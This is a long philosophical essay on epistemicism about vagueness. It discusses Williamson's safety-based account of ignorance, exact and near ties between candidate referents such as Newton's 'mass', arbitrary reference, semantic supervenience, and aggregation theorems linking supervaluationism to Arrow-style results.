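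Williamson defends the T-schema by asking what more an utterance could need to be true if things are as it says. A man's remark that he is thin is true if he is thin and false if he is not. Anyone who says that the remark is neither must explain how it could fail to be true other than by his not being thin. A supervaluationist can answer that nothing settles what "thin" means, but this answer relies on identifying truth with supertruth, which Williamson rejects.

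One can accept Williamson's T-schema without being an epistemicist. Wright (1995), in *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, says that the contradiction arises for anyone who describes a borderline case of "red" as one where neither "that is red" nor "that is not red" is true. Wright instead holds that when two people give conflicting verdicts about a definite case, at least one of them must have some cognitive shortcoming, whereas in a borderline case both verdicts can be beyond criticism. This description does not deny that one of the verdicts is true, so step 1 does not arise. Roberts goes further and accepts bivalence outright. The argument therefore challenges philosophers who believe in truth-value gaps, but it does not show that usage determines one referent.

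Sorensen has a separate argument, which Wright also rejects, against the idea that a predicate can have limited sensitivity. This means roughly that large differences can affect whether the predicate applies, but sufficiently small ones never can. Suppose that 10,000 grains make a heap, one grain does not, and someone removes the grains one at a time until one is left. If none of the 9,999 removals turned a heap into a non-heap, the last grain would still be a heap, so one of the removals must have done so. Supervaluationists can accept this conclusion too, just as they accept that childhood has a last day.

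### Why nobody could find the line

If "heap" has an exact boundary, it seems odd that people who have used the word all their lives cannot say where it is. Williamson's explanation begins with a general condition on knowledge called safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states that a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Williamson uses this condition to bring out how knowledge is structured, not as part of a definition of knowledge.

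Domosławski (2024), in *The omniscient speaker puzzle*, illustrates the condition with a tree that has exactly 10,000 leaves. Someone who glances at it can know that it has more than 100 leaves and fewer than a million. If he guesses exactly 10,000, he is right but does not know it, because he would have made the same guess if the tree had had 10,001. Knowledge gained from a glance needs a margin for error. If his estimates can easily be off by 1,000 leaves, he can know that the tree has more than 8,000 but not that it has more than 9,900, because only the first would still be true if the tree had 1,000 fewer leaves.

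It is less obvious how to apply this to a heap. We can count the grains in a pile exactly. If 100 grains arranged in a certain way make a heap, then any 100 grains arranged that way must make one. So if we truly believe that they do, no difference in the pile could have made that belief false.

In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson instead traces the danger of error to the word. He compares two ways in which "Jack is bald" could have been false instead of true. Jack could have had more hair, or people could have used "bald" very slightly differently, so that it expressed a more demanding property, which he writes as "bald\*". In the second case, Jack's scalp would be just as it is now. He would still be bald but not bald\*, so the sentence would be false. Native speakers would not notice the difference in meaning.

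Williamson uses John Hawthorne's term "semantic plasticity" for the tendency of a word's referent to shift when its use shifts slightly. What "bald" refers to depends on the whole pattern of its use in a community, and no speaker can survey that pattern or work out exactly what it implies. A person who correctly judges a borderline man to be bald could easily have expressed a false belief with the same words, had the community used them slightly differently. The judgement is therefore not safe, so it is not knowledge.

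Most epistemologists who discuss safety hold a belief's content fixed and vary the world. Williamson thinks there are reasons unrelated to vagueness to vary what a sentence means as well. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so varying only the world will never show that a belief in it is unsafe, even when someone believes it on a hunch and therefore does not know it.

### A line at 100 grains

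Suppose a language has 1,000 speakers, and each has a switching point, the number of grains at which they start to be inclined to call an ordinary pile a heap. Suppose also that the cut-off for "heap" is the average of these switching points, and that the average is exactly 100. Then 100 grains make a heap and 99 do not. This rule is only an illustration, because nobody has a formula for calculating what a word means from how people use it.

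If 100 of these speakers had each required 20 more grains before calling a pile a heap, the average would have risen by (100 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 2, and the cut-off would have been 102. Another speaker looks at a pile of 100 grains and thinks, "That's a heap." She is right. But if those 100 speakers had been stricter, she would have had the same thought in the same words, and it would have been false.

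Suppose that small changes like this could easily have put the cut-off anywhere from 95 to 105. Speakers can know whether a pile is a heap only if the answer is the same for all those cut-offs.

| Number of grains | Is the pile a heap? | Can speakers know the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 94 or fewer | no | yes |
| 95 to 99 | no | no |
| 100 to 104 | yes | no |
| 105 or more | yes | yes |

To discover a line at 100 grains, a speaker would have to know both that 100 grains make a heap and that 99 do not, and she cannot know either. Williamson uses this to explain why sharp lines seem so hard to believe in. We can never identify a pair of piles that refutes the sorites premise, and we mistake this inability for a reason to think that no such pair exists.

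The same reasoning explains higher-order vagueness, the unclarity about where the borderline cases begin and end. If the cut-off had been 105, with the same margin, it could easily have been anywhere from 100 to 110, and speakers could not have known that 107 grains make a heap. With the actual cut-off, they can know this. But they cannot know that they know it, because they could easily have been in a situation where they could not know it. To know that they know, they need a pile of at least 110 grains, and each further level of knowledge requires five more grains.

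This explanation works only if a small change in use can change the referent. That is easy to imagine with "heap", because the candidates differ by a single grain. Newton's "mass" has two well-separated candidates, and a small change in how physicists used the word would have switched its referent only if the two fit almost equally well. If proper mass fit much better, semantic plasticity gives no reason to think we could not know that Newton meant it.

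### Lucky words and unlucky guesses

Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, argue that Williamson's explanation of our ignorance fails even if he is right about sharp lines. They accept those lines for most of the paper and attack the principle that connects them to ignorance. Under this principle, which they call metalinguistic belief safety, a person knows something only if, roughly, they could not easily have held a false belief by accepting the same sentence with a different meaning. They describe a series of beliefs that violate the principle but are still knowledge.

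An invented example shows why someone might agree with them. Imagine that astronomers vote late at night on whether to change the definition of "planet" so that it includes Pluto again and nothing else new. The proposal fails by one vote. An astronomer who slept through the meeting wakes up and thinks, "The Sun has eight planets." If one voter had changed sides, she would have woken up with the same sentence in her head, and it would have been false. She still seems to know how many planets the Sun has, because she has excellent evidence about the solar system and was lucky only about what "planet" means.

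Williamson could reply that a changed vote was not an easy possibility in the sense that matters to knowledge. According to Domosławski, Williamson thinks nobody can say without circularity how similar a case must be to count, or how much weight to give each respect of similarity. Adam Sennet objects that circular explanations do not explain much. Williamson answers that they can still reveal structural features of knowledge, though he agrees that people who used the account to decide hard cases would probably get some of them wrong. If the account is circular in this way, it cannot give an independent reason to treat the astronomer's luck as harmless but not the luck of someone who guesses about heaps.

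Magidor and Kearns also argue that even if the principle were a correct condition on knowledge, it would not show that we *cannot* know where a cut-off lies. The principle rules out a belief as knowledge only if the believer would have kept accepting the sentence after its meaning had changed. So an argument that nobody could know the cut-off must also show that nobody's opinions could change along with the meaning.

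Sennet has a puzzle in which ignorance remains without plasticity. In Domosławski's version, the cut-off for "rich" in some community is $40,000. One member, Barney, can detect every use of the word and knows how those uses fix its meaning. Whenever somebody's remark would move the cut-off, he arranges another remark that cancels the effect, which keeps the meaning of "rich" very stable. Jessica, who has no idea what Barney is doing, guesses that the cut-off is $40,000. Her guess is correct, but it isn't knowledge, and plasticity seems unable to explain why.

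An epistemicist could insist that Barney might easily have given up or chosen a different figure. Domosławski thinks there is a better reply, which he illustrates with the tree. A lucky guess about the number of its leaves is not knowledge, because the same glance could easily have produced the guess 10,001. We can show this without imagining that the tree had a different number of leaves. Jessica's method could likewise have led her to pick $40,001. On this version of epistemicism, our ignorance comes from our poor sensitivity to how language works, and semantic plasticity is only one way that insensitivity can lead to error.

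This reply seems to me the strongest one available to epistemicists, and it also handles the astronomer, whose method is a good one.

It does make the explanation less distinctive. Supervaluationists agree that Jessica's guess isn't knowledge, and they can say that no method would give her the answer because there is no determinate answer. The unreliability of her method explains why she doesn't know the cut-off if there is one, but it gives no reason to believe that there is one.

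### "Definitely" and "necessarily"

Vague sentences that could not have been false are a harder test. In *Epistemicism and modality*, Yli-Vakkuri (2016) asks how an epistemicist should interpret "definitely" in a language that also has the words "necessarily" and "actually".

Williamson illustrates the difficulty with the number 17. Suppose that 17 is a borderline case of a small number. Whether it is small could not have been otherwise, so if "17 is small" is true, it is true in every possible world, just as "0 = 0" is. A simple theory of meaning identifies a sentence's meaning with the set of possible worlds where it is true, so it gives these two sentences the same meaning. Since 0 is definitely equal to 0, it follows that 17 is definitely small. If "17 is small" is false, the same reasoning shows that 17 is definitely not small. Either way, 17 is not a borderline case, which contradicts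 the starting assumption.

Yli-Vakkuri's solution adds one further dimension of possibilities to the theory of "definitely". These are situations that speakers' knowledge does not rule out, and in some of them a borderline sentence actually expresses a different proposition from the one it does express. But on his view, which proposition a sentence *actually* expresses is not contingent, so these situations could not really have obtained. That looks awkward for Williamson, who thinks that an impossible situation is never close enough to present a danger of error. Yli-Vakkuri replies that a theory of the word "definitely" does not have to explain why some cases are indefinite, just as a theory of the word "light" does not have to explain what light is.

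Yli-Vakkuri also has a direct counterexample to the simplest version of the plasticity account, on which every true borderline sentence could easily have expressed a falsehood. To adapt it to the heap, let D be a complete, precise description of how the 1,000 speakers use the word, and consider the sentence "if people use 'heap' in way D, then 100 grains make a heap". Suppose people definitely use the word in way D. Then the sentence is borderline, because whether 100 grains make a heap is borderline. But if it is true, it could not easily have been false. If people had used the word in way D, it would have meant what it does now, and the sentence would still have been true. If they had used it differently, the "if" part would have been false, which in standard logic makes the conditional true.

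Williamson replaces the simplest version with an explanation that combines the plasticity of "heap" with the unreliability of the believer's method. He argues that anyone who believes this sentence could still easily have gone wrong in a similar way. Suppose the 100 stricter speakers had moved the cut-off to 102, and call the resulting pattern of use E. The believer would then probably have accepted "if people use 'heap' in way E, then 100 grains make a heap", which would have been false. The original belief is true only by luck, because the same method would have produced a false belief about a slightly different sentence.

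Williamson admits that more complicated cases are possible, such as creatures whose brains make them believe the sentence about D but never a similar sentence about any other pattern. He allows that they might, bizarrely, know it. If they also knew that people used the word in way D, they could infer that 100 grains make a heap. He concludes that the question would presumably not be borderline for them, although it could still be borderline for us. His defence preserves the link between vagueness and ignorance, but makes it relative to the believer.

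### How could usage fix so sharp a line?

All of these explanations assume that the line exists. Many philosophers find that hard to believe, because the way people use "heap" looks much too loose to fix an exact number of grains. People disagree about borderline piles, and they change their minds.

Williamson answers that usage "draws" a line only in the sense that it determines one. By this he means that two communities that use their words in the same way must mean the same things by them. He thinks that the way meaning depends on use may be too chaotic for anyone to survey, and that rival theories have no method for deriving meaning from use either. Keefe points out that this condition is too weak to produce a sharp line. A rule that identical exam scripts must receive the same mark does not settle where the pass mark is. Similarly, identical usage could always produce identical meanings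 even if all those meanings left some cases open.

Stephen Schiffer argues this point using sentences such as "it's raining here". On the epistemic view, a speaker who says this refers to a region with exact edges. Williamson replies that she can attend to such a region without being able to trace its edges, much as someone can refer to "this galaxy". This shows that we can refer to something with sharp boundaries without knowing where they are, but it doesn't explain what makes her remark about one region rather than another that differs from it by a millimetre.

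Pelletier and Stainton raise a different worry about hidden precision. If tiny changes in usage constantly move a word's boundaries, the word might change its meaning between the premises of an argument and the conclusion, so anyone who relied on classical logic would always risk an undetected equivocation. The risk is real but usually small. If the cut-off for "heap" moves from 100 to 102 grains halfway through an argument about a pile of 10,000, no sentence about whether that pile is a heap changes its truth value. Only arguments that depend on borderline cases are in danger, and epistemicists already think that we cannot know whether the premises of those arguments are true.

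Watson would keep bivalence but drop the single line between what a vague word applies to and what it does not. He argues that if meaning depends on something as untidy as use, we should expect the word to apply to a scattered set of borderline cases. Perhaps 97 grains make a heap, 98 do not and 99 do. He also thinks that our intuitions support only loose generalisations, such as that a speed very close to a fast one is also fast. Like "dogs bark", these allow exceptions, so they do not lead to the sorites paradox.

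His point about intuitions would help any epistemicist, but the scattering is harder to accept. It produces many pairs of neighbouring piles that differ in status instead of one, and it violates the penumbral connection that adding grains to a heap without rearranging it leaves a heap. Speakers disagree about where heaps begin, but hardly anyone would call a pile a heap and then deny that a slightly bigger pile of the same shape is one.

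Semantic theories usually treat the meaning of a predicate such as "bald" as a property that each person, in each possible situation, either has or lacks. The philosopher Paul Teller argued in 2024 that the whole dispute rests on this assumption. If it is right, bivalence follows immediately, and so does a sharp line between the bald and everyone else. Teller thinks Williamson takes the assumption for granted in his arguments for bivalence.

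His main evidence is Williamson's claim that reference can work by default. Williamson holds that if the facts about usage are not enough to place a man among the bald, that alone places him outside. But he can be outside by default only if there is already a collection with exact membership. Someone who doubts that usage gives "bald" an exact extension will not grant that, so the default rule provides no independent reason to believe in one.

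Teller keeps properties in the theory of meaning as useful placeholders for working out how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their parts. A physicist can use a simple law of friction without describing what happens between the atoms of two surfaces, and a linguist can assign "bald" a property without explaining how the word connects to the world. In practice, Teller thinks, people apply words by inexact methods and learn where those methods are safe. He accepts that sentences with vague words are therefore never true or false in the idealised sense semantic theories use, which brings him close to Braun and Sider.

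Williamson called it hypocritical to deny that vague sentences are true or false while still asserting them. Teller can answer that treating them as true or false does no harm in clear cases, and that speakers can usually tell when a case is clear. Teller's criticism weakens Williamson's proof of bivalence more than it weakens epistemicism itself, because an epistemicist could openly assume that predicates refer to properties and defend the assumption by the success of the theories that use it. But those theories require only that "bald" have an exact extension within each interpretation of the language. Supervaluationists give it one on every precisification, so the theories' success does not show that usage has selected a single precisification.

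## Can one of two exactly tied candidates still be the referent?

Williamson suspects that meaning depends on use in ways too chaotic for anyone to survey. If so, some untraceable pattern in people's remarks about heaps could favour a cut-off of 100 grains over one of 101. No such pattern can break an exact tie, because tied candidates do equally well by every standard that fixes reference, including standards nobody knows how to apply. If Newton's "mass" was exactly tied between proper mass and relativistic mass, nothing in his usage, hidden or not, favoured either.

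This gives opponents of epistemicism a short argument, the symmetry argument:

1. If a term refers to one candidate and not another, something makes it do so.
2. Only the facts that fix reference could do this, such as how people use the term, what caused them to use it, and how natural the candidates are.
3. In an exact tie, those facts favour neither candidate.
4. So the term does not refer to one of the tied candidates and not the other.

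Braun and Sider similarly hold that use, naturalness and causal relations do not determine a unique property as the meaning of an ordinary vague word such as "red". An epistemicist can deny this about "red" but not the third premise, which only states what an exact tie is.

An epistemicist could instead say that exact ties never happen, perhaps because one candidate is always more natural by some undetectable margin. Field's example of "*i*" makes that hard to believe. The two square roots of −1 have the same mathematical properties, so neither seems more natural or seems to fit usage better. Anyone who thinks "*i*" refers to one root and not the other has to explain how that is possible.

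### False by default

In several works, including *Imagination, Stipulation and Vagueness* (1997), Williamson defends the rule that reference can work by default, which needs no extra fact to break the tie. For whole sentences, the rule is that a meaningful sentence is false whenever nothing makes it true.

Fine's half-defined predicate "nice", which leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided, is an easy case. Nothing makes "nice" true of any of these numbers, so by default it is false of all three. "Nice" therefore refers to the property of being greater than 15, which is the narrowest of the eight tied precisifications.

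However, anyone who accepts the default can work out that 14 is not nice. The default therefore hasn't produced the hidden fact that epistemicists need, which is a referent that nobody can know.

The default can also lead to a new tie. Suppose people introduce a second word, "nasty", which applies to numbers below 13 and not to numbers above 15. By default, 14 is neither nice nor nasty, which causes no problem. But suppose they also stipulate that every number is exactly one of the two. Then if we apply the default to "nice" first, 14 is not nice, so it must be nasty, but if we apply it to "nasty" first, 14 must be nice. The stipulations for the two words are symmetrical, so there is no reason to start with either.

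Leitgeb (2023), in *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*, tests the default on a definition that mathematicians use. When they work only with real numbers, they define the principal square root for zero and positive numbers and leave it undefined for negative numbers. By default, then, no number is the square root of −4. If the same definition is read as covering the complex numbers, it still doesn't give −4 a root, so by default −4 again has none. But the standard extension of the definition gives it the root 2*i*. Williamson could reply that mathematicians changed the meaning of "square root" when they extended the definition. If so, anyone who completes a partial definition changes the term's meaning unless they fill every gap with "no".

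"Mass" is harder for the default to handle than either of these examples. As Eklund points out, "nice" lacks a determinate referent because its users have not said enough, whereas Newton said plenty about mass, but nothing in the world fitted all of it.

Weatherson's *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names* (2003) shows a problem with applying the default to names. Weatherson calls Williamson's strategy parasitic because Williamson accepts his opponents' explanation of when sentences are true, then counts every other meaningful sentence as false. John Burgess had objected that a patch on the border between red and orange would then be neither, although it must be one or the other. Weatherson replies on Williamson's behalf that there might be colours strictly between red and orange. The default also leaves "the patch is red or not red" true, because it applies only to simple sentences. It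 makes "the patch is red" false, and the ordinary rule for "not" then makes "the patch is not red" true.

Kilimanjaro is a harder case. Like "Everest", the name has many candidate chunks of matter, which differ slightly in mass. For each chunk, there is a sentence "Kilimanjaro has the same mass as this chunk." These sentences are all simple, and nothing makes any of them true, so by default they are all false. But Kilimanjaro coincides with one of the chunks and must have its mass. Epistemicists accept that one of the sentences is true, even if nobody can know which, so the default contradicts their view.

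An epistemicist might apply the default only to sentences about which atoms are parts of the mountain, which would exclude all the doubtful atoms and leave the smallest chunk. This repair doesn't work for "mass". The probe described earlier has a proper mass of 1 kilogram and a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. The default makes both "Its mass is 1 kilogram" and "Its mass is 1.25 kilograms" false, but one of them must be true if "mass" refers to either quantity. If we instead apply the default directly to "'mass' refers to proper mass" and "'mass' refers to relativistic mass", both are false and the word refers to neither.

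With "nice", the default could pick out the numbers that are nice on every precisification. Proper mass and relativistic mass agree only for objects at rest, but Newton was not talking about a quantity that only resting objects have.

By default, "same diamond" applies only when a stone both exists without interruption and keeps the same atoms in the same arrangement. The rebuilt diamond is then a different diamond, and so is one whose atoms were gradually replaced. But this default selects a third candidate rather than either of the tied ones. The third candidate combines their conditions, so its definition is longer than either of theirs, and a reference magnetist should rank it below them.

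### Referring without a reason

An epistemicist can hold that a term refers to one of two tied candidates even if nothing breaks the tie. Breckenridge and Magidor, in *Arbitrary Reference*, reach this position by thinking about mathematical proofs. A mathematician may write "let *n* be an arbitrary number", prove something about *n*, and conclude that it holds of every number. Breckenridge and Magidor think that *n* is then a particular number, such as 58 or 2,345,043, and that nobody can know which. On their view, it is simply a fact that "*n*" refers to that number, and the mathematician's thoughts and surroundings do not determine it.

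They think this explains why the proof works. Since the mathematician cannot know which number *n* is, the proof can use only properties that *n* shares with all the others.

They compare our ignorance about *n* with our ignorance about a coin toss whose result nothing yet determines. Most people accept the explanation that we cannot know the result because nothing in the present state of the world settles it. The coin's position settles the result after the toss, but nothing ever settles which number *n* is, so our ignorance about *n* is permanent. This explanation suits exact ties better than Williamson's appeal to semantic plasticity, because it does not depend on how the referent would have shifted if people had used the word differently.

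Breckenridge and Magidor suggest several other uses for the idea. For example, "*i*" could refer arbitrarily to one of the two square roots of −1, and "tall" to being over 1.80001 metres rather than over 1.80002. They agree with critics of epistemicism that our habits of speech do not determine which of these two properties "tall" refers to, but think that it refers to one of them anyway. Palmira, in *Arbitrary reference, numbers, and propositions*, uses the same strategy for numbers, which philosophers can identify with sets in several equally adequate ways.

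Haze (2016), in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, challenges the argument from proofs with an example about things that nobody has ever referred to. Presumably some of them are smaller than London. Let O be one of them. Then O is smaller than London, so something is smaller than London. The reasoning looks good, but if "O" refers to a particular object, then somebody has referred to that object, and the step that describes it as never referred to is false.

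Breckenridge, one of the two philosophers, has also changed his mind about part of the account. In *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, he now argues that when we move from "there are some such things" to "let *a* be one", we use "*a*" to refer to something that is only supposedly one of them, rather than to one of them. These objections weaken the main evidence that arbitrary reference ever happens, but they do not show that it is impossible.

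Even if the account of proofs is right, "mass" is a different sort of case, because Newton did not ask for an arbitrary choice the way a mathematician does by saying "let *n* be an arbitrary number." Breckenridge and Magidor imagine someone introducing a mathematical term by stipulating that it denotes an arbitrary one of the adequate candidates, but nobody introduced "mass" or "same diamond" that way. They can still extend their proposal to these terms, since their treatment of "tall" already requires arbitrary reference without a stipulation, but mathematical practice then gives the proposal much weaker support.

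Strangely, the extension also allows Newton's "mass" to refer to proper mass here and to relativistic mass on a distant planet whose physicists have written the same books as ours, word for word. Einstein would then have refuted the principle about momentum, while his counterpart there refuted the principle about observers, and nothing in either planet's history would reveal the difference. Breckenridge and Magidor consider a similar possibility for communities that use the same mathematical terms and do not find it very worrying.

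### Could meaning vary while everything else stays the same?

Most philosophers of language assume that two possible worlds cannot match in all their non-semantic properties and differ in their semantic ones, as Gasparri (2021) puts it in *Semantic Supervenience*. Breckenridge and Magidor reject this assumption. They imagine two worlds with the same non-semantic properties, where Jill says, "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman." "Pierre" refers to Jacques Chirac in one world and to Nicolas Sarkozy in the other.

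They rely on *Semantic Sovereignty* (2012) by Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor for the case against supervenience. According to Gasparri, Kearns and Magidor adapt familiar arguments about consciousness, which conclude that two physically identical worlds could differ in what their inhabitants experience. Kearns and Magidor use three thought experiments to argue that meaning could vary in a similar way. They add that giving up supervenience allows promising accounts of vagueness and arbitrary reference.

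Gasparri defends supervenience, although he grants his opponents that whatever is conceivable is possible. He begins with a simple case, a world exactly like ours except that "blue" means red and "red" means blue. Rebecca, who knows what the words mean, sees a blue mug and has to write down its colour. In our world she writes "blue", and in the other she writes "red". The marks on the paper differ, so the worlds also differ in a non-semantic respect.

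That reply works because Rebecca can tell the two candidate meanings apart and acts on the difference. Newton could not tell proper mass from relativistic mass, so he would have written the same words whichever one "mass" referred to. An exact tie therefore supports Kearns and Magidor much better than swapped colour words do.

Gasparri also objects that giving up supervenience would probably commit us to worlds that match ours particle for particle but in which "water" refers to liquid metal, to Easter eggs, or to nothing at all. Defenders of brute semantic facts can reply that usage narrows the candidates as far as it can, and brute facts determine the referent only among those that remain, so Jill's "Pierre" still has to refer to a Frenchman. This view is less extravagant, but they still have to explain why brute facts can break ties but never override usage.

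Breckenridge and Magidor mention and reject another option, that the same usage in the same surroundings always gives a word the same referent, but nothing explains why it gives that one. This would preserve supervenience, but they think it is worse than their own view because it replaces a brute fact that could have been otherwise with one that holds necessarily.

The name "*i*" may not be able to refer to just one of the two square roots of −1. Hattiangadi (2017) formulates supervenience in terms of mappings between individuals, so that any mapping that preserves their non-semantic properties must also preserve their semantic properties. Swapping *i* and −*i* preserves all their mathematical properties. If those are the only non-semantic properties that matter, the swap must also preserve the property of being what "*i*" refers to, so the name cannot refer to one root and not the other.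 Hattiangadi, citing Kearns and Magidor, holds that supervenience is false if the non-semantic properties leave out ones such as being identical to Socrates. But "*i*" is a persuasive counterexample to supervenience only for someone who already thinks the name refers to just one root, which the symmetry argument is meant to rule out.

### One referent, but no fact about which

Leitgeb keeps the epistemicist's logic but drops the brute facts. He calls his theory Ramsey semantics, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed how to replace a scientific theory's special terms with the claim that there are some things the theory is true of.

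Ordinary semantics presupposes that usage and the world determine exactly one interpretation of a language, and it defines truth as truth on that interpretation. Leitgeb drops this presupposition and claims only that at least one interpretation meets every constraint that usage and the world impose, and that a sentence is true exactly when it is true on that interpretation. He compares the constraints to the equation *z*² = *x* + *y*. If *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, then *z* is 2 or −2, and the equation does not determine which.

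On this view, "mass" refers to exactly one quantity, and "the probe's mass is 1 kilogram" is either true or false. The view keeps the T-schema and all of classical logic. But usage and the world do not determine which quantity "mass" refers to, and Leitgeb accepts that "truth may outrun the facts". His position is close to Roberts's supervaluationism without gaps, though Leitgeb builds the claim about one interpretation into the definition of truth.

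Two interpretations meet all the constraints on "mass", so one might ask which one Leitgeb means. He answers that his own phrase "an admissible interpretation" is also indeterminate. He borrows a logical device from the mathematician David Hilbert that makes the phrase stand for the same interpretation throughout the theory without determining which one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap illustrated the device with the phrase "an *n* such that *n* is 1, 2 or 3". We cannot find out whether that number is 1, and Carnap said this is not because we lack factual knowledge.

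Leitgeb notes that his disagreement with Breckenridge and Magidor may be partly about words. They say there is a semantic fact about which Frenchman "Pierre" refers to, and he says there is no fact of any kind about this. The difference seems to be more than verbal, because Breckenridge and Magidor allow that an omniscient being might know who Pierre is, while on Leitgeb's view there would be nothing for such a being to know.

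Both sides reject the first premise of the symmetry argument, that something must make a term refer to one candidate rather than another. But Leitgeb concedes the indecision view's most important claim, that there is no hidden fact about the referent.

### Combining the candidates' verdicts

The symmetry argument has a mathematical counterpart in the theory of group decisions. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat each way of interpreting a language as a perspective. In one of their examples, a nineteenth-century court case in New York, an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. "Whale oil is fish oil" was true on the everyday understanding of "fish" and false on the scientific one. The court followed the everyday perspective and found for the inspector.

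In their model, each perspective makes every sentence in a finite set either true or false, in accordance with classical logic. The set contains the negations and conjunctions of its sentences. An aggregation rule takes the verdicts of all the perspectives and returns an overall verdict on each sentence. The following table, adapted from theirs, applies four rules to three perspectives.

| | A | B | A and B | not A | A or not A |
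|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective 1 | true | true | true | false | true |
| Perspective 2 | true | false | false | false | true |
| Perspective 3 | false | true | false | true | true |
| **Majority** | true | true | false | false | true |
| **Follow perspective 1** | true | true | true | false | true |
| **Supervaluationism** | neither | neither | neither | neither | true |
| **Subvaluationism** | both | both | both | both | true |

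Majority rule fails here because it makes A and B each true but "A and B" false. Subvaluationism, the mirror image of supervaluationism, counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one perspective, so a sentence can be both true and false.

List and colleagues then state five conditions that a good rule might meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of classical verdicts.
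- **Consequence-closed truth:** whatever follows from true sentences is also true.
- **Global unanimity preservation:** if the perspectives agree about every sentence, the overall verdicts are the same as theirs.
- **Sentence-wise independence:** the overall verdict on a sentence depends only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence.
- **Sensitivity:** every perspective can make a difference to the overall verdicts in at least one situation.

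They prove that only supervaluationism meets all five conditions. If we replace the second condition with a mirror-image condition about untrue sentences, only subvaluationism meets all five. Classical truth, which allows no gaps and no sentences that are both true and false, satisfies both the second condition and its mirror image. A rule that produced classical truth and met the other four conditions would therefore have to be both supervaluationist and subvaluationist, which is impossible when there are two or more perspectives.

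These conditions can't all hold, and epistemicists can give up sensitivity. List and colleagues prove that if the number of perspectives is finite, the only rules that then deliver classical truth are those that follow just one perspective. They call such a rule a dictatorship and take it to capture the structure of epistemicism, with the one correct precisification as the dictator. The theorem is closely related to the economist Kenneth Arrow's result about voting.

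With two perspectives, independence means that whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which of them make it true. The logical connections between sentences, together with the other conditions, ensure that the same pattern of support has the same effect for every sentence whose truth can vary. If a sentence is true on the first perspective and false on the second, classical truth requires either the sentence or its negation to be true overall. If the sentence is true overall, support from the first perspective alone is enough, so the rule always follows the first. If the negation is true overall, the rule always follows the second for the same reason.

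Such a rule cannot treat tied candidates alike. Suppose it follows the first perspective, on which "mass" means proper mass, and so makes "mass is the same for every observer" true. If that sentence were instead false on the first perspective and true on the second, the rule would make it false overall, although it would still be true on exactly one of them. A rule that treated the candidates alike would give the same result in both cases.

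This makes sensitivity hard to give up in an exact tie. We have a reason to ignore the other candidates when one fits best, but not when they tie. The theorem about supervaluationism is therefore most persuasive for exact ties. But it does not show that truth is supertruth. Roberts could accept the result as an account of when sentences are *determinately* true, and Leitgeb could say that truth follows one perspective although nothing determines which.

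List and colleagues describe several ways to escape their theorems by relaxing other conditions. If perspectives differ only about the cut-off for a single vague word, we can order them by cut-off. When the cut-offs for "heap" are 99, 100 and 101 grains, majority rule always agrees with the middle perspective, so it delivers classical truth without favouring any perspective in advance. This doesn't work for two tied candidates, because neither is in the middle and a majority of two is both of them. Other approaches drop independence. One settles some sentences by majority before working out the rest, and another looks for the overall verdicts that differ least from those of the perspectives. These methods also need a tie-breaker when there are only two perspectives and they disagree.

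Williamson's default is an escape of this kind that needs no tie-breaker. It treats candidates alike by counting a simple sentence as true only if every candidate makes it true, and then works out the truth of compound sentences from their parts. But this violates independence. "The probe's mass is 1 kilogram or 1.25 kilograms" is true on both candidates, but it counts as false because neither half is true on both. Weatherson's objection about Kilimanjaro arises for the same reason.

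The theorem about classical truth also requires a finite number of perspectives. If there are infinitely many, as there may be for "tall", some rules produce classical truth without following any single perspective, although nobody can construct such a rule explicitly. This exception does not apply to "mass", which has only two candidates.

A better reply for epistemicists is to reject List and colleagues' assumption that the overall truth of a sentence depends only on the perspectives' verdicts. They can say that reference also depends on how the candidates relate to usage and to the world, so two situations with the same verdicts may still differ in which perspective is correct. Perhaps the rule for "mass" follows proper mass because proper mass is more natural, in which case following that one perspective would not be arbitrary.

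The reply is good whenever the candidates differ in some way that matters to reference. In an exact tie they do not, so an epistemicist who still insists on a single referent must posit a brute fact about meaning that makes one candidate the referent. An epistemicist who rejects such facts can accept the indecision view of exact ties and remain an epistemicist about words such as "heap", whose candidates may never be exactly tied.

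## What changes when the candidates are almost tied?

The symmetry argument does not apply to a near tie, because something favours one candidate. Usage may fit one slightly better, or one may be slightly more natural. Often each candidate does better by a different standard, and the referent then depends on how much each standard counts.

When two candidates are almost tied, a small change in the weight given to length can change which one scores higher. Under the scoring rule, a candidate's score is its fit minus *w* times its length. Suppose that people accept 100 sentences containing some term. Candidate A makes 95 of them true and has a definition of length 10. Candidate B makes 97 true and has a definition of length 12. A scores 95 − 10*w* and B scores 97 − 12*w*, so A scores higher when *w* is above 1, B scores higher when *w* is below 1, and they tie when *w* is exactly 1.

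| Weight *w* | A's score | B's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86 | 86.2 | B |
| 1 | 85 | 85 | neither |
| 1.1 | 84 | 83.8 | A |

The weight determines how fit trades off against naturalness. At a weight of 1, one more true sentence offsets one extra unit of length. B makes two more sentences true and is two units longer, so the candidates tie.

Some weights are clearly wrong. At a weight of 0, naturalness does not count, so "London" could refer to Sydney just as well as to London. A weight of 5 is too high. If we add a candidate C that makes only 60 of the 100 accepted sentences true but has a definition of length 2, C scores 50, A scores 45 and B scores 37. The term then refers to C, even though C makes 40 of the accepted sentences false. But ruling out 0 and 5 does not help us choose between 0.9 and 1.1.

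### A hidden winner or no winner

An epistemicist can say that the weight has an exact value that nobody knows. If it is 1.1, the term refers to A. This suits epistemicism much better than an exact tie does, because the referent no longer depends on a brute fact about one particular word. The epistemicist still has to explain what makes the weight 1.1 rather than 0.9, and why nobody can find out. If the weight doesn't depend on how people talk, semantic plasticity can't explain our ignorance of it. Domosławski's account of lucky guesses explains it better, since any method that led someone to 1.1 could as easily have led to 0.9.

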